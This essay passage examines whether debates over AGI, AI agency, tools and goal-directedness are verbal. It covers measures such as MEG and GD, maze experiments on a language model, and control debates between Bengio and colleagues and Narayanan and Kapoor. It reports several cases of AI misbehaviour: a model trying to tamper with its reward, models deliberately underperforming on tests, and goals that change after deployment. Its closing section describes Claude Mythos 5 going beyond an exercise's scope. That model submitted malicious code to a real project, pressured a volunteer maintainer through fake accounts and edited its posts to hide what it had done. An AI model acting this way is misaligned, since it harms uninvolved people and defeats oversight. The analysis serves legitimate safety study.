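However, neither sense is much use for thinking about AI. Nothing could be general-1, and general-2 is too easy to satisfy. A cheap home computer with unlimited memory and time could try every possible program until it found one that fitted the data, and nobody would call that a general intelligence. People want to know how many of the things that matter to us a machine could learn with the time, data and computing power we actually have. This third sense, general-3, lies between the other two and comes in degrees. The two men do seem to disagree about it.

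They disagree most clearly about language models. LeCun said that models that turn the world into a sequence of tokens (small units of text) would not get us to AGI: "It's just not going to happen." He thinks intelligence requires predicting the consequences of actions in the physical world, which is far messier than text. Hassabis counted today's large models among the systems that are general in his sense. In the same month, his DeepMind colleague Shane Legg said that a "minimal AGI", able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

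Even this disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Legg's minimal AGI is close to what Ruth calls AGI-1, and the models of late 2026 already do many human cognitive tasks. LeCun could accept that and still make his comparison with the cat. He and Hassabis would disagree about the machines if they made different predictions about something more specific. For example, Hassabis might say that a system made mostly from a language model will be able to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030, and LeCun might say that it won't.

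On Chalmers's working definition, though, their disagreement about language models is not part of their original dispute, because learning whether language models can cope with kitchens wouldn't change anyone's mind about whether *human* intelligence is general. The original dispute mostly dissolves, but the one about language models was always separate and remains. LeCun's remark about vocabulary applies only to the original dispute, and a reader who applied it to both would wrongly conclude that two of the best-known people in AI expect much the same things.

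LeCun has since helped to propose a replacement for the term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) recommend aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) instead of AGI. A system with SAI can learn to outdo people at every important human activity, and can also take on tasks that are beyond us. The new term does avoid one problem, because people can use it without deciding whether humans are general.

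The proposed term would not help Ruth and Omar much. They would still have to agree on which activities are "important", and Johnson's objection that "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter contains a value judgement applies to that word too. They would also have to agree on how quickly, and with what resources, a system must learn before we say that it "can learn" to exceed us, which is the old question about efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI should specialise, and seek superhuman performance that way. Someone could adopt their term and still think that the best way to build a superhuman chemist is to build a very good all-round model first. That dispute is about how to build the machines, and it would continue whichever term people used.

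## When one side calls AI an agent and the other a tool, are they answering the same question?

The second premise of the argument for catastrophe is that some capable machines will be agents. A common reply is that AI is only a tool. Both positions had influential statements in 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warned that the leading companies were trying to build agents that people might permanently lose control of, and proposed a kind of powerful AI that is not an agent. Two months later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that they view AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

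The side that calls AI an agent and the side that calls it a tool may not be contradicting each other, because "agent" has several established meanings and "tool" has at least two.

### Thin and thick agents

Computer scientists have usually set a low bar for calling something an agent. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This includes a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists this definition with six later ones from computer science, most of which add goals. Wooldridge (1999) defines agents as computer systems that act autonomously to meet their design objectives. Shavit and colleagues (2023) call a system agentic if its actions consistently help to achieve goals over an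 extended period and nobody specified its behaviour in advance. These are thin senses of "agent", because a system qualifies by how it behaves, whether or not it has anything like a mind.

Some thin senses of "agent" don't include goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports that Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, runs without direct control and learns from experience. A system could be an agent in their sense, or in Russell and Norvig's, and have no bearing on the argument for catastrophe, because that argument's second premise is about goals.

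Philosophers usually use "agent" in a thick sense, which requires more than a pattern of behaviour, though they disagree about what else it requires. On the view that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call intentional, you act as an agent when your beliefs and desires cause what you do, as when you reach for a cup because you want coffee and think there is some in it. On another view, an agent must be able to step back and reflect on what it does. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can wonder why they eat under stress and resolve to stop. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) ties agency to the idea that some things are "up to" the agent. At a symposium described in Facal's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agents pursue their own ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign to them. Formosa, Hipólito and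 Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives".

An engineer who calls a coding system an agent and a philosopher who says it isn't one may therefore agree about everything the system does. The engineer may mean that it carries out long tasks without step-by-step guidance, and the philosopher that it did not choose those tasks, in which case each could accept the other's claim. Facal reports that at the symposium, the AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj traced many disagreements about AI agency to this problem of translation. According to *Active Inference* (2026), there was once a "strong" definition of AI agency that included beliefs, intentions and a grasp of one's obligations, but AI researchers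 adopted a "weak" one centred on autonomy and goal-directedness.

The requirement that an agent choose its own ends is less clear than it looks. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose goals depend heavily on biology and upbringing. If getting goals from outside were enough to disqualify a system, it would disqualify people too. One can answer that people can examine the goals they started with and give some up. That seems a better requirement, but it concerns what a system can do with its goals rather than where they came from, and researchers could test an AI system for it.

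### Do companies trade on the ambiguity?

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that people throughout the AI industry benefit from moving between a word's modest meaning and its more exciting one. (A polysemous word has several related meanings.) They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word so that people think of its familiar meaning, while keeping the technical definition in reserve in case anyone objects. For example, a company says "agent" and the public imagines something with initiative and judgement. If a critic complains, the company can explain that an agent is just a program that maps inputs to outputs. LaCroix and colleagues call an ambiguity strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

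Their evidence for the word "agent" is mainly a description by Google, three headlines and the popularity of the phrase "agentic AI". Google describes AI agents as software that pursues goals and completes tasks for users, with reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy. One of the headlines, which followed Google's announcements in 2025, was "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?"

These examples aren't enough to support the charge of glosslighting, which involves a retreat, or at least a readiness to make one. LaCroix and colleagues quote nobody at Google falling back on the narrow definition. Google's description also doesn't clearly use a thick sense of "agent" to begin with. Apart from the word "reasoning", it is close to what both Wooldridge and Shavit and colleagues meant by an agent, and the goals in it are explicitly the user's. The headline about blame also makes sense for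 a thin agent, since somebody has to pay when such an agent books the wrong flight, and most readers would probably expect the company to.

Their case is better for "reasoning". Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper that introduced it is titled "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", but its text leaves open whether the model is really reasoning.

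Whether "agent" misleads the public depends on what people infer when they hear it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a classic animation by Heider and Simmel in which people saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of a few geometric shapes. Many people will surely ascribe intentions to flight-booking software called an AI agent, but they might do so whatever it is called, since they did it with shapes that nobody had to call agents. One could measure the word's effect by describing the same software to two groups, using "agent" with only one of them, and comparing what they come to believe.

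LaCroix and colleagues also conflate the two senses themselves when they say that what is new about agentic AI is "not *agency*" but the rebranding of old architectures. They describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. That description is fair, but it counts against agency only in a thick sense. In a thin sense, agency depends on what the system gets done, so a loop that completes a day's programming unaided is an agent even if its parts are familiar. They grant in a note that "agent" has a legitimate technical use, and say they are concerned about the drift away from it.

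### Splitting agency into parts

One remedy is to stop asking whether a system is an agent and ask in what respects it resembles one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, suggests this, and so did Sebo at the symposium. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) had already named four characteristics that go with increasing agency, such as how directly a system affects the world and how far it can achieve a goal without a specification of the means. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds on that list and arrives at five dimensions, most of them with a minimal and a more demanding level:

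- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, a system seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations, so that crediting it with a goal helps us predict what it will do. Bacteria and chess programs pass, and a pocket calculator doesn't. At the higher level, the system represents how good various outcomes are and works out which action leads to the best one, where a less sophisticated system merely repeats what has paid off before.
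- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start itself. A highly autonomous one also owes its behaviour more to what it has learned than to what its designers built in.
- **Efficacy.** The system changes the world without needing a person to act on its output.
- **Planning.** The system has learned that some results are useful as steps towards others. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
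- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. On Dung's proposal, it is enough if the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them.

The last dimension is roughly what philosophers had in mind when they asked for a thick agent. Dung treats their requirement as one dimension among several, so a system can score well on planning and badly on intentionality without anyone having to decide whether it is "really" an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave out human-like mental states and rate systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale runs from systems that can act only as someone dictates to systems that perform every task without oversight.

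However, the names of the dimensions can be as ambiguous as "agent". Both accounts include "efficacy" but define it differently. For Dung, a language model that only produces text doesn't have even minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it works in, and they count influence that passes through people. On their scale from 0 to 5, a system that could comprehensively reshape its environment by influencing people scores 4, the same as a robot with an intermediate impact on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would therefore give a 4 to a chatbot that could talk a government into almost anything, while Dung would say that it lacks efficacy.

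The broader notion is more useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI without robots could still increase its power by covertly influencing leaders, paying people to do things or hacking infrastructure.

### Agency relative to a frame

A profile still assumes that each entry has a correct value. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that an entry has one until someone makes further choices. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions in light of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without making a decision that the system itself does not settle.

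1. **The boundary.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the world. With a program that learns through a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or only around the last few layers.
2. **The source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its own fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. One way to make this precise is to draw up a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. But Kenton and colleagues, who developed the method, note that whether it finds an agent depends on which variables we put into the diagram.
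3. **The goal.** We can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had a goal. A rock wants to roll downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants the room at 20 degrees. The general problem is easy to see in reinforcement learning, where a goal takes the form of a reward that the system tries to maximise. Suppose the reward is zero whatever happens. Then every way of behaving earns the same total, every way of behaving is optimal, and no observation could show that a system is not pursuing this "goal". To exclude such cases we need a further principle, for instance that we should only ascribe a goal when doing so helps us understand the system.
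4. **Adaptation.** Take a program that follows a fixed rule and always gives the same output for the same input. If any change of output counts as adaptation, the program adapts whenever its input changes. If only a change in the rule counts, it never does.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. Since being an agent just means meeting the four conditions, they conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame.

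The argument by Abel and colleagues shows that we have to choose a frame, but not that the choice is arbitrary, as they claim. Some frames are more useful than others. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a person standing on the track has a good reason to measure it relative to the ground. If we choose the frame that best helps us predict things, we will treat the chess program as wanting to win and the rock as wanting nothing. Dung, who uses a test of this kind for goals, thinks the patterns it picks out are objective. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof yet and don't know how a frame should be selected. A system could also count as an agent on every frame that anyone would seriously use.

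The argument does explain how two people can watch the same software and disagree about whether it is an agent. One means only the language model, which produces text and stops, while the other includes the program that feeds the text back and carries out the commands in it. If they don't notice that they are talking about different things, their dispute is verbal. A similar confusion arose when GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the software around the model.

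### Two meanings of "tool"

Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about thick agency. For Bengio and colleagues, agents observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. They say that the catastrophes they warn about do not come from systems that develop malice like a villain in a story. When Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", they are objecting to technological determinism, the idea that technology determines what happens to society. Someone can agree with them and still think that a program can run an office by itself.

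A system can be both an agent and a tool. Freire and colleagues define an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while people remain responsible for its objectives and limits. When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, they mean that people can control it. Bengio and colleagues instead distinguish a "useful tool" from a "dangerous competitor" by how agentic the system is. A driverless taxi with a reliable off switch is a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense but not in Bengio and colleagues' sense. Both sides could still approve of it, since Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents might be safe.

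Their own proposal, which they call Scientist AI, is meant to be a tool in both senses. One part produces theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. It isn't supposed to prefer any outcome in the world. They argue that an AI poses the danger they fear only if it combines intelligence, goals and a wide enough range of possible actions. If so, removing the goals would remove most of the danger, even from a very intelligent system.

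### What remains without the words

We can ask at least five questions about the systems without using the words "agent", "tool", "agentic" or "agency". The table shows how each question bears on the five-premise argument for catastrophe.

| Question | Kind | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| How long do AI systems work without further instruction? | Descriptive | Evidence for premise 2 (they will pursue goals) |
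| Do they take steps that nobody asked for? | Descriptive | Evidence for premises 3 and 4 (their goals will conflict with ours, and some will seek power) |
| Will people build far more capable systems that pursue goals across many kinds of task? | Predictive | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Will people keep those systems under effective supervision? | Predictive | Premises 4 and 5 (some will seek power, and will succeed) |
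| Which systems should people build, and how should they treat them? | Normative | Not a premise |

The two sides have little to dispute on the first question. Both can accept the reported figures for how long Astra works on its own. Some people call chatbots tools because they do nothing until someone types a prompt, and Dung denies that ChatGPT has minimal autonomy for the same reason. But a single prompt can start a system that then works all night, and a timer can supply the prompt. How long a system keeps going seems more important for judging risk than who starts it.

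The second question needs care because a system can do something nobody asked for in two ways. If I ask it to book me a trip to Lisbon, it will have to pick an airline, and I want it to. If it takes out a credit card in my name to pay for a better hotel, it is still carrying out my request, but in a way I would have forbidden. The argument for catastrophe requires the second kind of behaviour on a much larger scale. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report that one of its models tried and failed to tamper with its own reward. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this too, because their case for safety does not depend on the systems having the right goals.

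The two camps do disagree about how much people rely on AI today. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. They complain that each side grows more certain of its own reading as more data comes in.

The two sides disagree more about predictive questions, such as what people will build. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already objected that studies of very advanced AI typically assumed a single rational agent with a utility function, an idealisation drawn from models of human decision makers. Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, so they don't think advanced AI has to take this form, but they predict that profit and military competition will push companies and governments towards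 it. Narayanan may not disagree. In a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one participant took him to expect that AI will eventually become more than a narrow tool, but later than many people think. According to the same comment, he had said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

The main disagreement is about supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can control AI systems without first aligning them (making sure they have the right goals), and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They think that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that a system with the wrong goals and less power than its supervisors would have reason to behave well until the balance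 of power changed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, also disputes that control is enough. It expects advanced AI to spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a more autonomous system saves people more work only because they direct and check it less. A firm that reviews every step therefore gives up much of what it paid for. This puts firms under steady pressure to supervise less, and the pressure will grow as the systems become more reliable at ordinary work. Firms won't necessarily stop supervising their systems, since they also have reason to avoid expensive mistakes.

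Supervision also matters for the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and reporting the results back to it. In the terms of Abel and colleagues, the model has no goals if we draw the boundary around it alone, but the system does if we include the person or program that runs the loop. Bengio and colleagues would add guardrails to block dangerous answers, and they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter thought the proposals did steer AI away from agency, but that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents and that its safeguards looked likely to fail against superhuman abilities.

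The two sides agree more on the normative question than their vocabulary suggests, because both want people to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Bengio and colleagues don't want anyone to build superintelligent agents until there is a way to make them safe. Much of this difference comes from their different predictions about supervision, and would shrink if they came to agree on those. Some might remain, because people who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether to accept it.

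### What the argument for catastrophe needs

The argument depends on two predictions, that people will build very capable systems that pursue goals and that supervision of at least some of them will fail. Facts about today's systems are evidence for these predictions but are not premises of the argument. We can infer little about what companies will sell in ten years from an AI that stops after every answer. A system that works for hours on its own today may still be easy to switch off.

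It does not need thick agency. A goal that someone assigned can conflict with what people want, simply because that person described it badly. So Cossette-Lefebvre's observation that AI systems get their goals from us, even if it is entirely correct, leaves premise 2 standing. Formosa and colleagues' remark about rigid boundaries is different. If AI systems really could not depart from the objectives their designers intended, premise 3 would be in trouble. Bengio and colleagues deny that they are so confined. They describe how a system can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing, and then different behaviour once people put it to use. This is a factual disagreement, and it would be easy to miss in a paper about what genuine agency is. (Whether such a system *really* has a goal is a further question, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure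 it.)

The argument also doesn't need any claim about how we should treat AI, so saying that we should treat AI as a tool doesn't contradict it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The prediction that people will keep control of AI contradicts the argument's conclusion, but the prescription doesn't, because someone who expects a catastrophe can agree that people should keep control and still fear that they won't. The prescription could still help make the prediction true if enough people followed it.

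## Does the risk depend on whether AI systems really have goals?

Suppose someone tells an AI system to make a computer program pass a test it keeps failing. The system spends three hours editing the program, running the test and reading the error messages, until the program passes. One observer says the system had the goal of passing the test. Another says it had no goal, because a language model only predicts text, and this one was imitating what a programmer would type next. If the second observer is right, premise 2 of the argument for catastrophe, that some AI systems will pursue goals, may seem false.

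That doesn't follow if the two observers expect the same behaviour. A system that imitates a determined burglar well enough will empty the house. But "it has a goal" and "it only imitates" can also lead to different predictions. An imitator should do what programmers usually do, even when that won't get the program through the test. A system with a goal should do whatever will get the program through, even if few programmers would do it, such as rewriting the test so that nothing can fail it. So part of this dispute is about what a system does when the usual action and the effective one come apart. (The argument for catastrophe doesn't need goals in a thick sense, which requires desires or self-chosen ends, any more than it needs thick agents.)

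### Five signs of a goal

Philosophers, psychologists and AI safety researchers have proposed many definitions of goal-directedness without agreeing on one. Five ideas recur in what they write:

1. A goal has to rule something out. If every possible way of behaving counts as pursuing some goal or other, we learn nothing from hearing that a system has one.
2. Crediting the system with the goal should help us predict what it does, and help more than a description of its parts would. Hardly anyone could work out a chess program's next move from its code, but anyone who treats it as wanting to win can predict that it won't give away its queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance".
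3. The behaviour should adapt. When circumstances change, a system with a goal switches to whatever now achieves it, while a creature of habit carries on as before.
4. The system should take account of distant consequences. Writers on AI safety stress this much more than psychologists do, since the dangers they have in mind, such as seizing power, take time to pay off.
5. The system needs only a little ability, but it should use what it has efficiently. A poor chess player may want to win as much as a champion does.

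Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, explaining its behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. Other writers say a system has a goal only if it searches through possible actions and chooses the one that scores best, which a thermostat doesn't do. Two people who know exactly how a thermostat works can therefore disagree about whether it has a goal, and their dispute is verbal. Much less is known about how AI systems work, and researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether they have goals with a measurement.

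### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Roughly, MEG is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a certain outcome than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and then moves left or right. Suppose that it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. How goal-directed is it with respect to getting the cheese? The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

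MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

- U is the utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
- π is the system's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action in each situation.
- D is a decision, n_D is the number of options the system has at that decision, and Σ_D adds up the results over all its decisions. The mouse makes one decision, with two options.
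- Pa_D is the information that the decision can depend on, in this case the position of the cheese.
- π′ is a rival policy that we use to predict the real one. For each level of success at U, the candidate is the most random policy that achieves exactly that level, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. "Max over π′" means that we pick the candidate that predicts best.
- E_π takes the average over what the system really does.

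The first logarithm is a score for the prediction. It is zero if π′ gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. The second logarithm is the score for a random guess.

The best prediction for this mouse is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, the average score for this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference between these scores, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible value for one decision with two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of zero.

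A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because failing so reliably is no accident either, and they explain how to add a minus sign for anyone who would prefer a negative score in such cases.

The measure handles some puzzle cases well. A system always scores zero for outcomes that it can't affect. When nobody knows what a system might be pursuing, researchers can calculate its score for every utility function in some range and take the highest. But the range has to leave out utility functions that reward the system for doing whatever it does, since any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score on one of those. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

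A low score also doesn't show that a system has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the agent's score for reaching it fell, although the agent still behaved perfectly. A bigger target is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was heading there. They advise reading MEG as a measure of how much *evidence* a chosen set of facts provides for goal-directedness.

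One of their theorems is relevant to premise 4, that AI systems will have reason to gain power. If an agent's actions now can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then the agent must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect long-term goals early, but it also means that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a system pursues something, such as money, for its own sake or as a means.

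### Two mice that do equally well

The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not be very hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to tell these cases apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal:

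GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average result on the task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result possible with the system's relevant abilities. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, however limited they are.

Two imaginary mice each reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The first always follows its nose, which is poor and points towards the cheese only 80 per cent of the time. The second has a perfect nose but follows it only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise wanders at random, sometimes finding the cheese by chance.

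| | Poor nose, always follows it | Perfect nose, often ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese | 80 per cent of the time | 80 per cent of the time |
| MEG, given the cheese's true position | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GD, which allows for ability | 1 | 0.6 |

Two people could agree about every fact in the table and both be right, even if one says that the mice are equally goal-directed and the other says that the first is more goal-directed. If Pa_D were what each mouse smells instead of where the cheese is, MEG would also distinguish the mice, and the first would score 0.69.

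Everitt and colleagues tested language models with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of a small set. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. To estimate R*, the researchers first tested how accurately the model could judge a block's height when that was its only task. Most models did worse on the whole task than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work on any model whose abilities can be tested separately.

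GD concerns a goal that the tester supplies, which limits its use for judging risk in a way that better tests wouldn't fix. A model that put its full effort into harmless tasks would score 1, while one that had some other goal and deliberately did badly on the test would score low.

### Looking inside

If behaviour can mislead, perhaps researchers should examine the system's internal workings. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start from the idea that some policies need more foresight than others. A system can do well by taking the nearest reward when nearly every step earns one, but it has to plan when rewards are sparse. They therefore define a policy's goal-directedness as the likelihood that it came from optimising a sparse reward, divided by the likelihood that it came from a less demanding process, such as optimising a dense reward or choosing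 actions at random. A classifier trained on examples of each estimates this ratio.

Xu and Rivera also tried this on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies to predict every token in a set of mathematics problems and others to predict only one random token per problem. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on different problems, and it placed copies trained to predict ten tokens per problem between the two groups.

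The classifier evidently detects something about how a model was trained, but it is less clear whether this has much to do with goals. In a maze, a sparse reward forces a system to look ahead, but a language model that learns from one random token per problem still only has to predict that token. Xu and Rivera present the experiment as preliminary and as an analogy.

### If nothing measures it, is the dispute verbal?

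Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. At best, they argue, it measures how well a particular formal model fits a system. They have objections to behavioural measures and to internal ones:

- Goals can be more or less specific. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? An observer has to choose one of these before calculating a score, and outside toy examples the possibilities multiply.
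- Formal models usually contain a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, what one does depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.
- Different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.
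- A goal may not be wholly inside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese although all it represents is something yellow.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera than it seems. Xu and Rivera read a network's activity while it was running, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard used its raw weights, which are much harder to interpret. The two-mouse problem shows that goal-directedness can be hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

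Even if no measure of goals is objective, not all disputes about whether a system has a goal would be verbal. Hilliness has no single objective measure either. People could measure it by average slope, range of heights or number of summits, and those who use different measures may have a verbal dispute about whether Wales is hillier than Slovenia. But a dispute about whether there is a steep climb on the road to the next village would not be verbal.

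Disputes about the mouse divide in the same way. If one person says that it wants cheese and another says that it just wants food, they can test this by offering it bread. Goals can be more or less specific, but the choice between these two descriptions isn't arbitrary, because they lead to different predictions. But Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how strong a want has to be before it counts, and whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese. Two people could answer these questions differently even if they agreed about what the mouse would do in every possible situation, and they would then disagree only about how to use the word "want".

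Rajcic and Søgaard reject this reading. They say the problem goes deeper than language, since it remains even after we settle on working definitions of "cheese" and "intention". A working definition does leave many cases open, but in each one we can either look for a difference in behaviour or refine the definition, with one exception that I know of. The exception comes from the view that wanting something is partly *feeling* a certain way. On Chalmers's view of consciousness, a dispute about whether the mouse feels anything may be a bedrock dispute. No measure of behaviour would settle it, and the answer wouldn't affect what the mouse does next.

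### A language model in a maze

Researchers can learn more by combining the two approaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to move through a grid to a target square, one step at a time, with the whole grid shown as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

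The model made more mistakes on larger grids and in denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so its success didn't depend on accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time.

Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. When the usual action differed from the effective one, the model mostly did what would get it to the target, but it had a noticeable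 tendency to do what people in games normally do. A combination of "it has the goal of reaching the target" and "it imitates" predicts this behaviour better than either does alone.

They trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It was vague about walls, but on average it located the target to within two squares. They could then check whether the model's wrong moves made sense on the reconstructed map. On average, 58 per cent of the wrong moves were the best available on that map, though some would be by chance, as there are only four directions and more than one can be right. This is a way to find out whether a system that moves the wrong way is mistaken about where the target is or lacks the goal of reaching it.

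The same activity carried some information about what the model would do next. After the model had reasoned about its move, a classifier could predict the move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But the researchers had little success changing the model's moves by altering that activity. Altering a single layer of the network had no effect, and only altering every layer at once did. So they have shown that the model contains something like a map and a plan, but not that it uses them to choose its moves.

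### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

Mazes are artificial, but in July 2026 a much more capable system acted in the real world in a way that many people would naturally describe in terms of goals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had connected the models to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. To explain what happened, AISI's *Incident Report* states that the agent "pursued its goal persistently".

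The method of elimination bars that sentence, along with the words "goal", "want", "pursue", "try" and "aim". The events are still alarming when described without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created several accounts under false identities and posted messages from them urging the project's maintainer, a volunteer with no connection to the exercise, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts, and the new versions looked harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

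Two people who agree on all this may still disagree about why it happened. One may think Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise and would have stopped if it had known otherwise. The other may think it would have carried on anyway. This is a real disagreement, because they expect different behaviour in a case where the evidence is clear.

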